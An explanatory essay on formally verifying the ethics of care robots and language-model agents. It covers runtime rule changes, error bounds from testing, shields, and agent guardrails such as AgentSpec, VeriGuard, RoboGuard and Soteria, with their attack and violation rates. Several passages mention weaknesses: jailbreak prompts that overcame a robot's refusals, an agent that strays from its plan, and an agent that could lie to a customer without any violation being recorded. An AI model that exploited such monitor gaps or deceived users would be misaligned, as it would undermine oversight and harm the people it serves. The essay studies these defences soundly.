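Developers can't know every resident's preferences when they write the rules. Calinescu and colleagues cite work by Partis and colleagues on "norm-aware workflow adaptation", in which a machine changes how it carries out its tasks in response to norms it learns about during use. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) similarly uses changing norms to guide a machine's plans. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a style of programming in which behaviour depends on context. Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to change a machine's behaviour during use without losing the guarantees from development.

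If a change only takes options away from the robot, engineers' proofs of what it never does still hold, because the robot can't do anything it couldn't do before. They do need to check its duties again, because the change may have removed the only way to fulfil one. For example, if the resident bans the robot from her bedroom, the camera still never records without consent, but the robot may no longer be able to tell whether she has fallen there. A change that gives the robot a new option can break prohibitions as well as duties, so engineers need to check both again.

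Engineers also have to check a new rule together with all the existing ones. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that changing one requirement may create a conflict elsewhere, even if the change fixes another conflict. The timing of a change also matters. If a physiotherapist extends the rest between exercises from one minute to three while a patient is resting, someone must already have decided which limit applies to that rest.

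With SLEEC@run.time, people can upload a new model of the rules while the robot is working. SLEEC experts write the rules, and an administrator configures the system and reads its logs. Patients currently have no formal role in changing the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues say the rules could reflect individual patients' preferences, and suggest that a later version could let patients negotiate an obligation with the robot.

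A resident should be able to withdraw consent or ban the robot from a room immediately, without waiting for an engineer, although the robot should tell her if this means it can't detect a fall there. A company should need her agreement and a new check before it lets more people see the camera picture. Calinescu and colleagues also allow temporary overrides of the rules. These should have an expiry time so that an exception for one emergency doesn't become permanent.

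Software can also leave the decision to a person. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) uses a language model to advise the operator of rescue drones on safety, ethics and regulations when conditions change. In one test, a drone with a nearly empty battery had to land on a neighbour's lawn, and the advice included not collecting data over private property. The operator decides what to do, so the advice doesn't guarantee that the drone will avoid filming the neighbour.

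Whoever changes a rule also needs to know why it exists, so the experts' disagreement about consent could have practical consequences. An administrator might remove the consent rule after a change in the law if the records describe it only as a legal requirement, but would have a reason to keep it if they also mention the patient's autonomy.

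## Do guarantees hold for machines that learn or use language models?

Most of the proofs so far concern decisions that somebody wrote down as a program or a rule. An engineer can find the line in the care robot's program that stops the camera, and a model checker can follow every path that leads to it. A neural network that turns a sound recording into the output "the resident said no" has no such line, because it calculates the output using thousands or even billions of numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit examples. A proof would also need an exact definition of which sounds mean "no", and the engineer uses a network because she can't write one.

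A language model is even harder to verify, because its input can be any text and it may answer the same question differently each time. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, verifying a whole system that contains a language model before it runs is currently impractical. Engineers instead prove a limited fact about a network, estimate its error rate from tests, or use ordinary software to check an unverified network's actions before it takes them.

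### Proving a fact about a network

A typical limited fact is that small changes to one input don't change the output. For a recording x of the resident saying "no", the property is:

for every recording x′ that differs from x by at most ε at each point: output(x′) = "no"

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which units output zero, the whole network is a linear formula, which software can check exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once. In 2017, Katz and colleagues did this with a program called Reluplex, for 300-unit networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They proved, for example, that within stated ranges of distance and speed, the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict"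 when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Those networks had only five inputs, and "straight ahead" corresponds to a range of angles, but no range of numbers corresponds to "the resident is refusing". The property above covers only recordings that are almost identical to x, so it doesn't cover the same woman speaking with a cold or politely saying "I'd rather you didn't".

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

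Suppose an engineer tests the robot on 3,000 refusals, and it recognises all of them. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. For n trials without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n. Showing an error rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without an error.

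This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions in the flat resemble those in the test. If the 3,000 recordings came from 30 people, and the robot's mistakes depend mainly on the speaker's voice, the engineer has closer to 30 trials. The robot could then fail for up to 9.5% of voices. Recordings from a quiet laboratory don't show how well the robot would work in a bathroom with the tap running. After the manufacturer retrains the network, the engineer has to repeat the whole test.

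### A perfect rule and a missed refusal

Even a small error rate limits what a proved rule can achieve. Rule R3 lets the care robot call for help after a fall if the user assents, and Calinescu and colleagues link this condition to the robot's voice recognition. Suppose the voice recognition mistakes 1% of refusals for assent, and the software that enforces the rule never fails. The robot, following R3, then calls for help against the user's will after 1% of her refusals, and better enforcement software can't reduce this rate.

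The same error affects the camera. If the resident refuses 200 times a year, the robot films her against her will twice a year on average, and the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The robot could ask her to confirm each answer. It would then miss only one refusal in 10,000 if the two errors were independent, but slurred speech is likely to affect both answers.

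Treating every unclear answer as a "no" would protect the resident from the camera, but under R3 it would delay help after a fall, as it did for the unconscious user.

### Shields and normative supervisors

The idea of surrounding a learned component with checked rules became popular in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a "shield" for such programs. An engineer writes a safety property in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. Software then calculates the states from which the machine can stay safe whatever happens around it, and the shield blocks any action that would leave those states. The machine can still learn to choose among the remaining actions, and the proof holds regardless of what it learns, but it depends on the simplified model. If an engineer models people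 as walking at no more than one metre per second, a robot arm's shield may not protect someone who trips.

Neufeld and colleagues applied a similar idea to norms in 2021. Their "normative supervisor" uses a theorem prover for a logic of duties and exceptions to determine which actions are allowed at each step. If every available action breaks a norm, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. They tested it in Pac-Man on a program that had learned to score points, adding norms against eating ghosts.

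### Checking a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or moving a robot. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that software checks before each action. A rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, it must ask the user first. The response can also be to stop, take a different action, or have the language model reconsider.

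*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both a short program that decides whether an agent's action is allowed and the conditions the program must meet. A verifier then proves that the program meets those conditions. While the agent is working, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the program's inputs, such as an email's recipients.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model that never receives the user's messages translates these rules into temporal logic formulas about the places and people on the robot's map. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and rejects any plan that violates them.

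*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans before the agent acts. In one example, an airline agent has to cancel a reservation. Its first plan looks up the booking and checks that it is less than 24 hours old, but the verifier rejects the plan because it doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown. A monitor then checks each action, because the agent may not follow its plan.

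| System | What software checks | What a language model does | Violations without and with the system | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | each action, using hand-written rules | nothing, unless a rule requires it | hazardous household instructions carried out: up to 79% → 0% | safe tasks completed: 59% → 54% |
| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | each action, using a proved program | writes the program and fills in its inputs | successful attacks: 50–64% → 0% | tasks completed: 57–85%, against 62–100% with no attack |
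| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | each plan, using temporal logic | writes the formulas | unsafe plans in simulation: 92% → 2% | all safe tasks still completed |
| Soteria (He and colleagues) | each plan, then each action | drafts the rules and writes the plans | violations per model and test set: 11–42 → 0 | more tasks completed without a violation |

The ranges cover different language models and, for Soteria, different test sets. The rows are not comparable because each team used its own tasks and definition of a violation.

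### Zero violations of which rules?

Wang and colleagues wrote their household rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, covers 96 risky cases. The 0% result therefore shows that people can write effective rules for hazards they know about. When He and colleagues tried AgentSpec on airline, retail and computer tasks, it left 7 to 37 violations for each combination of language model and test set.

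Soteria had no violations in 207 tasks with any of four language models, but its design almost guarantees this result, because its monitor blocks any action that would break a formal rule and He and colleagues count violations of those same rules. They also corrected wrongly formalised rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The rules cover only what an observer can determine from the agent's tool use, so an agent that lies to a customer about her options could still have no recorded violations.

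The proofs about plans accounted for little of the drop to zero violations. On the airline tasks, checking plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one language model and from 27 to 24 with another, and the monitor eliminated the rest. Checking plans is more useful for rules that require a later action, such as the rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that blocks forbidden actions can't make the agent do this, but a verifier can reject a plan that leaves it out.

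Plans also help an agent find another way when the monitor blocks an action. With the language model Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Soteria cost about $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 with no safeguard. On the computer tasks, it was cheaper than the unprotected agent but completed fewer tasks, 18.6% against 30.2%. He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". That is fair only if a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure.

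Miculicich and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much the proof adds. Like VeriGuard, a language model that judged whether each action broke the policy, with no proof, reduced successful attacks to 0%. In a separate test of VeriGuard's components, successful attacks had already fallen to 0% before the researchers added formal verification. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more tasks, for example 63% instead of 40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

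Much depends on what happens after the software finds a violation:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| end the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| block only the suspicious tool | 0% | 44.6% |
| tell the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| block the tool and let the agent make a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

All five versions check actions against a policy in the same way, so a proof about the policy would apply equally to the useless version and the best one.

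RoboGuard's tests on a physical robot show why a failure rate of zero should be reported with its sample size. The robot received 35 prompts designed to overcome its own refusals. It made an unsafe plan every time without RoboGuard and never with it. If the 35 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe plans with RoboGuard would be 8.2%. However, the prompts were five phrasings each of seven harmful tasks. If the result depends mainly on the task, the sample is closer to seven independent trials, which would give an upper bound of 35%.

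### A rule about approval needs a record of approval

Rules for agents often concern the order of events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which is about agents that assist military staff, points out that violations usually arise from a sequence of actions rather than a single one. For example, deleting a file is fine if the user has approved it first.

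Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five rules of this kind on existing records of agents' actions. The rules require approval before an agent takes an irreversible action, switches off protections, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes devices or settings. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. For banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

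The fault lay in the records in that collection, not in the logic. They contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky words would have given the same results, and they propose twelve kinds of information that future records should include. Similarly, if a care robot's log shows when the camera was on but not when the resident agreed, nobody can use the log to check whether she consented.

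Translating the records into events also caused mistakes. The researchers' software searched for the letters "ack" as a sign of approval and found them in the names of unrelated tools for Slack, a messaging service.

### Errors between language and logic

A theorem guarantees that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever plan the robot proposed. Ravichandran and colleagues add that safety therefore depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant. The failures in their tests came from the formulas, which a language model writes. In some cases, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the theorem still held.

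Language models can also write rules that are too strict. When Wang and colleagues asked one to turn a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule, the rule banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. The paper reports that the model's household rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives their recall as 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so it isn't clear whether the rules missed about 4% of them or about 29%.

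In VeriGuard, a language model can also introduce errors after the proof. The instructions for filling in the program's inputs include an example of a message addressed to "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson". The sample answer gives an email address for Dona, although the message doesn't contain one. A proved rule against emailing people outside the company would then check an address the model had made up. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users must check the formal conditions by hand, but that check wouldn't catch this error.

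### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, and not only about its individual actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
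- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Other people should be able to check the proof. The world model can include probabilities, so the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

For the care robot, such a model would have to include whether the robot calls an ambulance when it shouldn't, whether an unwanted ambulance upsets the resident, and whether she then hides her next fall.

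Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols rather than the world, and that researchers lack sufficiently detailed models and data for systems as complex as the human body. Existing systems have a smaller version of this problem. RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and creates a rule against colliding with a person only after the robot has found that person. Soteria's proofs assume that descriptions of the agent's tools are correct. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) emphasises that, for robots in general, the guarantees engineers can achieve depend on how faithful the model is and how much calculation it requires.

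A short calculation shows how much this objection matters. Let b be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and w the probability that the model is wrong in some important way. Then:

P(harm) ≤ b + w

If b is one in 100,000 and w is 5%, the limit is 5.001%. A proof that made b 100 times smaller would barely lower this limit, so the effort should go into testing the world model.

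The defence of contracts also applies here: people can test an assumption once someone has written it down. Such testing works well for collision avoidance, where engineers can measure distances and speeds, but less well for consent or dignity, for which they have only proxies.

### Raising a machine with formal properties

Drechsler and Plump want to use formal properties to influence a language model while it is still developing. They draw on Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one could build a child-like machine and educate it, and on a recent proposal that language models should acquire values along with their abilities. In their approach, Formal Raising, software would use formal properties to choose training examples, give feedback and later select the machine's actions.

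Each property has a priority, and the program compares two actions from the highest priority down until they differ, as the aircraft's software did with landing sites. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is:

| Action | Protection of life (priority 100) | Truthfulness (priority 50) |
|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | violated | satisfied |
| give false information | satisfied | violated |

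The program chooses the lie because protection of life has the higher priority. It does this without a rule that allows lying to save a life, and it still records the lie as a violation. Some properties, such as non-discrimination, can be strict, which means the program rejects any action that violates them if an alternative doesn't. If two actions have the same violations at every priority, the program reports that it can't decide, so that a person can choose or add another property.

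The example offers only two actions. Refusing to answer might violate neither property, and the program would then choose it over the lie, but only if something had suggested it as an option. The program also needs as input that the truth would endanger a life. If a language model mistook the resident's worried daughter for an attacker, the same comparison would make the robot lie to her about where her mother is. The guarantee therefore depends on how someone or something has classified the situation, which is also Drechsler and Plump's caveat about the label "manipulative".

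Using the properties in training wouldn't remove this weakness. A model trained on many examples to put life before truth may nearly always do so, but that is a statistical result rather than a guarantee. Drechsler and Plump say it remains difficult to preserve a rule's strict meaning when it becomes part of a training objective. They also consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They suggest instead specifying its interfaces, tool use, memory operations and most safety-critical decisions. So far, they have built the program that compares actions and outlined how it could be used in training.

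## Which limits do logic and moral disagreement set?

Better sensors, more data or a corrected formula would fix many of the weaknesses described so far. Other limits would remain even if engineers made no mistakes, because they follow from theorems about computation or from the nature of moral rules.

### A checker for every program

No checker can correctly determine, for every robot program, whether the robot could ever record without consent. Suppose one could. For any program P that has no access to the camera, one could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, records without consent. The new program breaks the consent rule exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

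Rice's theorem generalises this result. For any property of what programs compute, no program can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply the halting problem to a moral choice. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, together with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her if it can. There is a right answer, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. But no program can find the right answer for every possible piece of software, even with unlimited time.

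This remains true even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly. She could hide an arbitrary program inside it, so that when the switch receives an input of length n, it runs the hidden program for n steps and sends the train to the workers only if the program has finished by then. Every run is short, but the robot would have to solve the halting problem to find out whether any input is deadly. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

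*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verification system's guarantees are total. That is right about a checker for all programs, but the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program.

Rice's theorem also doesn't cover every property. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes an earlier argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that controlling an arbitrary intelligent machine would require solving the halting problem. Fox finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether it is possible to decide if an arbitrary machine is moral. One clear exception is speed. A program can check whether another always finishes within 1,000 steps, because in that time the other program can read only the first 1,000 symbols of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases. However, a property outside the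 theorem's scope may still be undecidable. One example is whether the railway software ever reaches its deadly instruction, so Englert and colleagues needed a separate proof that this is undecidable.

The best reply is that engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. The Care-O-bot model had finitely many states, so a checker could visit them all and stop. Engineers can also reject any design they can't check. The robot guard lacks this option, because detaining an innocent engineer forever would wrong her. A regulator who refuses an unverifiable care robot may lose a good product, but that is usually a much smaller wrong.

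Englert and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind themselves. The producer would have to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, although finding one may be impossible. They also acknowledge that the cases in which a program must fail could be rare and contrived.

Their more practical worry is that a government could use the theorem as an excuse and call an unlawful killing by its weapon "provably unavoidable". The reply to the theorem also answers this excuse, because nobody forced the government to deploy a weapon whose program it couldn't check.

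### Too many plans to compare

A problem that a program can solve in principle may still take too long to solve. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) determines how much computation various ethical theories would require of a machine.

A machine designed to achieve the best outcome can't evaluate its actions one at a time, because their effects can interact. For example, two medicines may be safe separately but dangerous together. The order of actions may matter too, such as whether the machine asks permission before or after filming. The first row of the table comes from Stenseke, and the others follow from the same counting rules.

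| Possible actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Checking the last number of plans at a billion per second would take about 210 years. This assumes that the machine already knows how good each plan is, but predicting a plan's consequences is also hard. No known method quickly calculates the probabilities for every network of causes and effects, and approximating them is hard too.

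Following rules can take much less computation. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule in which a machine checks two actions against five preferences of each of eight billion people. That takes 80 billion comparisons, or 80 seconds at a billion per second. The machine would first need data on all of these preferences.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows if a perfect machine must find the best plan in every situation, however complicated. But he proposes that a moral theory should demand only what an agent can compute with its resources. If he is right, a robot that misses the best of 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans has not necessarily done anything wrong. He adds that his results may have limited relevance for many real systems, and that problems such as deception and dignity in care robots have little to do with these calculations.

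Engineers can respond by limiting the search to short plans. With 20 possible actions, there are only 400 plans of one or two actions, even if order matters. A robot can compare them all, and a checker can prove that it never picks one when another of them is better. The guarantee must state this limit on length, because a plan with three actions might have been much better.

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe how limited resources force a trade-off between how many beings an agent considers (moral breadth) and how thoroughly it reasons about their effects on each other (moral depth). They regard ethical theories as efficient strategies for different kinds of problem, not as rival accounts of moral truth. The care robot's designer might have to choose between having it briefly consider the interests of everyone in the building and having it carefully consider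 the resident's. Efficiency alone can't justify leaving out the neighbours, so people should be able to see who was left out.

### Two wounded people and one robot

Suppose the resident and her visiting sister are both bleeding badly in different rooms, and the robot can treat only one of them in time. Let A mean that it treats the resident and B that it treats her sister. O again marks a duty, and ◇ means "it is possible that". Five plausible statements lead to a contradiction:

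1. The robot ought to treat the resident: OA.
2. It ought to treat her sister: OB.
3. It can't treat both: ¬◇(A ∧ B).
4. Two duties add up to a joint duty: (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B).
5. Ought implies can: O(A ∧ B) → ◇(A ∧ B).

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that the robot ought to treat both. By statement 5, it can, which contradicts statement 3.

Statement 4 is hard to give up within standard deontic logic because it follows from two basic principles, the axiom that Stenseke writes as O(A → B) → (OA → OB) and the rule that every logical truth is obligatory. "If A, then if B, then both" is a logical truth and therefore obligatory, so applying the axiom twice turns OA and OB into O(A ∧ B). Rejecting the joint duty therefore requires a different logic and probably different software.

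Philosophers have proposed several ways out, and each changes what a checker should test.

| Way out | Statement rejected | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the duties | 1 or 2: the lower-ranked duty doesn't bind here | the robot breaks a duty only to keep one of equal or higher rank |
| Drop the joint duty | 4 | the robot treats at least one person in time |
| Accept a remainder | none by itself | the robot treats one person and does what it still owes the other |

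Ranking works best when the duties are of different kinds. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, assigns norms to fixed levels. Moral norms have a value of 6000, legal ones 5000, physical safety 3500 and etiquette 1000, and the higher level takes priority in a conflict. Much depends on who assigns the levels. Someone who files "don't burn the resident" under physical safety instead of morality moves it from above every legal norm to below them all. Ranking also doesn't help the robot choose between the two sisters, because the robot owes both the same thing. The property in the table holds whichever sister it treats.

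If the engineer drops the joint duty and checks each duty separately, every robot fails because one sister always goes untreated, so the checker can't distinguish a good design from a bad one. The weaker property G (both bleeding → F[0,1] (A ∨ B)) requires the robot to start treating one of them within a minute. This rules out a robot that stands in the hall because it can't decide.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the joint duty. He also argued in 1965 that a duty doesn't disappear when someone has a good reason to break it. That person may still have a duty to apologise, explain or repair the harm. An engineer can add this remaining duty to either of the other solutions, for example by requiring the robot to call a neighbour to the second sister immediately. This makes the property more demanding and closer to what most people would expect of a decent helper.

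The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. A checker can help designers do this by finding situations in which the robot can't meet all its duties, as it did with the fall and the smoke alarm. Putting a bandage in each room, for example, might save the second sister, although it wouldn't resolve the philosophical problem.

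### When a rule fits and is still wrong

A set of rules can be free of conflicts and still have gaps. Turing remarked in 1950 that no set of rules covers every circumstance. His example was a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, which gives no clear answer if a fault makes both light up. Stopping may seem safest but could cause trouble later. He distinguished such rules of conduct from the laws that determine what someone or something actually does. A care robot without a rule about gas leaks will still do whatever its program determines during a leak, which may be to carry on cooking.

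Jonathan Dancy's objection goes further. On his view, particularism, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it, or not matter, in another. The resident's request for her coat is normally a good reason to bring it. But if she asks at three o'clock on a winter morning because she thinks she is late for school, the same request may be a reason to call the nurse.

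An engineer can reply with a defeater, such as "bring the coat unless it is night and she is confused." A particularist will point out that the building might be on fire, in which case she needs the coat. The engineer can add that exception too, and the list need not be endless. If the robot can distinguish only 20 yes-or-no conditions, a finite table could specify an action for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. In its stronger form, Dancy's point is that two situations with the same combination may differ morally. If the robot can't detect confusion, no rule written in its vocabulary can treat her request for the coat differently when she is confused.

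Engineers can also leave undecided cases to a person, as Drechsler and Plump's program does when two actions tie. For example, they can require the robot to ask the nurse whenever no rule applies. This would help with the gas leak, if the robot can detect gas, but not with the coat, because a rule applies there and gives a clear answer. The resident, the nurse and the family therefore need a way to object in cases the robot treats as settled.

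Stenseke points out that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose so that courts can interpret them in new situations, and that people can appeal. But a court usually has more time to decide than a nurse who receives a question while someone is lying on the floor.

Engineers can also judge a machine case by case instead of by its rules. Dyoub and Lisi describe an "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, in which a machine passes if enough of its choices match an ethicist's. A particularist might prefer this test to a proof about rules. But the result covers only the cases tested, and another ethicist might have chosen differently.

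### A proof of whose ethics?

Dennis and Fisher note that people don't generally agree about the right answer to many versions of the trolley problem, and that small changes in the story can greatly change their views. A proof can't settle such disagreements, because it shows only that a model of the robot satisfies a specification, whatever that specification requires. For example, a company could specify that the robot always recommends the most expensive care plan, and prove that it does.

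The proof gives no ethical reason to accept S, but it can make an ethical dispute easier to resolve. Without the proof, a resident who dislikes what the robot does would not know whether its rules are bad or it is breaking them. If the proof's model and assumptions fit her flat, she knows the robot is following its rules and can direct her objection at the rules and the people who chose them. Dennis and Fisher argue that the developer or the organisation using such a machine is responsible for ensuring that its reasoning is ethical, because the machine can't choose its own criteria of right and wrong.

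A checker can also show where a disagreement matters. Suppose the nurse wants the robot to call for help after every fall, and the resident wants it to call unless she is responsive and refuses. A checker that compares the two specifications would find that they differ only when she is responsive and refuses. They can then discuss that case without agreeing on the relative importance of autonomy and health. This helps only if the resident can see the specification and influence it. If her insurer supplies the robot on fixed terms, she may be unable to do either.

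Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. For a realist, S is a hypothesis about what is right, and it can be false even if everyone in the flat has agreed to it. Anti-realists deny that such independent facts exist. Many of them would treat S as an expression of what people value or have agreed on. They can also find fault with S, for example because it conflicts with the group's other values or because the group left out the resident.

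Both can accept a proof that the robot follows S and have reason to revise S when a counterexample shows something they find unacceptable. Both would call the smart home that left people in a fire a mistake. They disagree about what would make S wrong if everyone affected had considered every consequence and still approved. Engineers rarely face that situation, so they can do most of their work without settling the question.

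### How dressed is dressed?

Some disagreements are about where to set a threshold. One resident may consider herself dressed in a nightgown, while another wouldn't want the neighbours to see her in one. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* lets each user score her clothes between 0 and 1 and set the total at which she counts as dressed. In its example, she needs a total of 0.8, so a nightgown (0.8) or a dress (1) is enough, as are a shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) together. Only the highest score in each category counts, so extra pairs of socks add nothing.

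This is a sensible way to give the user control over a vague word, but the paper's formula and algorithm can give different results. If she scores shirts and trousers at 0.5 each, the formula adds the scores to get 1.0, so she counts as dressed. The algorithm includes equal scores only once, which gives 0.5, so she counts as undressed.

The robot estimates the woman's distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each has three levels, which gives 81 combinations, and somebody has to choose a level of distress for each combination. In the paper's example the estimate is 0.635, just above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although she is undressed. A woman who is crying quietly with a normal pulse might not reach the cut-off, in which case the robot would keep them closed.

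The fuzzy calculation only estimates how distressed she is, although the paper presents the method as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas. The rule and the cut-off determine that distress above 0.6 outweighs privacy, and the paper reports no user tests that would support either. The action is still all-or-nothing, although a robot could open the curtains halfway.

Translating the rules can cause a further problem. The paper's general translation of "when c₀ then a₀, unless c₁, in which case a₁" is "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁", which considers the exception only when c₀ is false. If c₀ is the user's request, the robot would open the curtains for anyone who asks, dressed or not. The paper's curtain rule avoids this by making "the user is dressed" the first condition.

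*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) comes closer to replacing all-or-nothing compliance. It proposes converting each norm into a function that measures how far a machine complies, so that a controller can adjust the machine's behaviour continuously. A robot that calls for help ten seconds after the deadline could then score much better than one that calls two hours after it, whereas both would violate an ordinary property.

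A guarantee would still need a cut-off, such as compliance of at least 0.9 at all times. That suits deadlines and distances, where a small violation is better than a large one, but it suits consent much less well. If the score were the share of recording time with consent, a robot that filmed the resident against her will for one of every hundred hours it recorded would score 0.99.

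## What would count as a checkable guarantee?

A company's claim that its care robot is "formally verified" is more useful to the resident if somebody outside the company can check it. Standards, laws and defence policies set out what developers should do, write down or test, but none of the main ones requires a proof.

### What standards and laws ask for

IEEE, an engineering association, has two relevant standards. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes a process in which engineers ask people which values a system affects and derive requirements from the answers. A company can follow this process and still build a robot that violates those requirements. IEEE 7001 is closer to a test because, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it sets measurable levels of transparency so that others can determine how far a system complies. At one level, a robot must explain its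 latest action when the user asks. A tester can easily check whether the robot answers, but the answer may be wrong.

Under the British standard BS 8611, designers should look for "ethical hazards", which Luckcuck describes as potential sources of psychological, societal or environmental harm. He adds that waiting until a system is in use to discover such harms is itself unethical.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. A proof can cover the stop button, but not whether nurses rely on the robot too much. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system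 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Which date applies to a care robot, if either does, depends on how the law classifies it. Calinescu and colleagues count the Act among the laws that bind their robot ALMI.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and document how they have dealt with them. For some machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning, an outside body must also assess the design. The regulation is mainly about physical safety, but it also mentions psychological stress from interacting with a machine.

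Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), defines these as weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive requires tests and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. It also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes from the 2012 edition. The phrase does not specify which levels are appropriate. *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no current method links the desired properties of a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine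 teams.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to develop a test with its ASIMOV programme.

| Standard, law or programme | What it mainly asks for | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | a process | whether the company consulted people and recorded requirements |
| IEEE 7001 | a test | whether the robot reaches a stated level of transparency |
| BS 8611 | a process | whether designers looked for ethical hazards and reduced them |
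| AI Act, Article 14 | a design people can oversee, with documents to support it | whether the controls and instructions exist and work |
| Machinery Regulation | documents, and an outside assessment for some machines | the risk assessment and the safety measures |
| Directive 3000.09 | a review process and tests | whether officials approved the weapon, and on what evidence |
| ASIMOV | a test, still at the research stage | how a system scores in stated scenarios |

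A company could submit a proof as part of its evidence for most of these. But IEEE 7000 covers how a company works, so a resident who reads that her robot complies with it still doesn't know what the robot will do when she falls.

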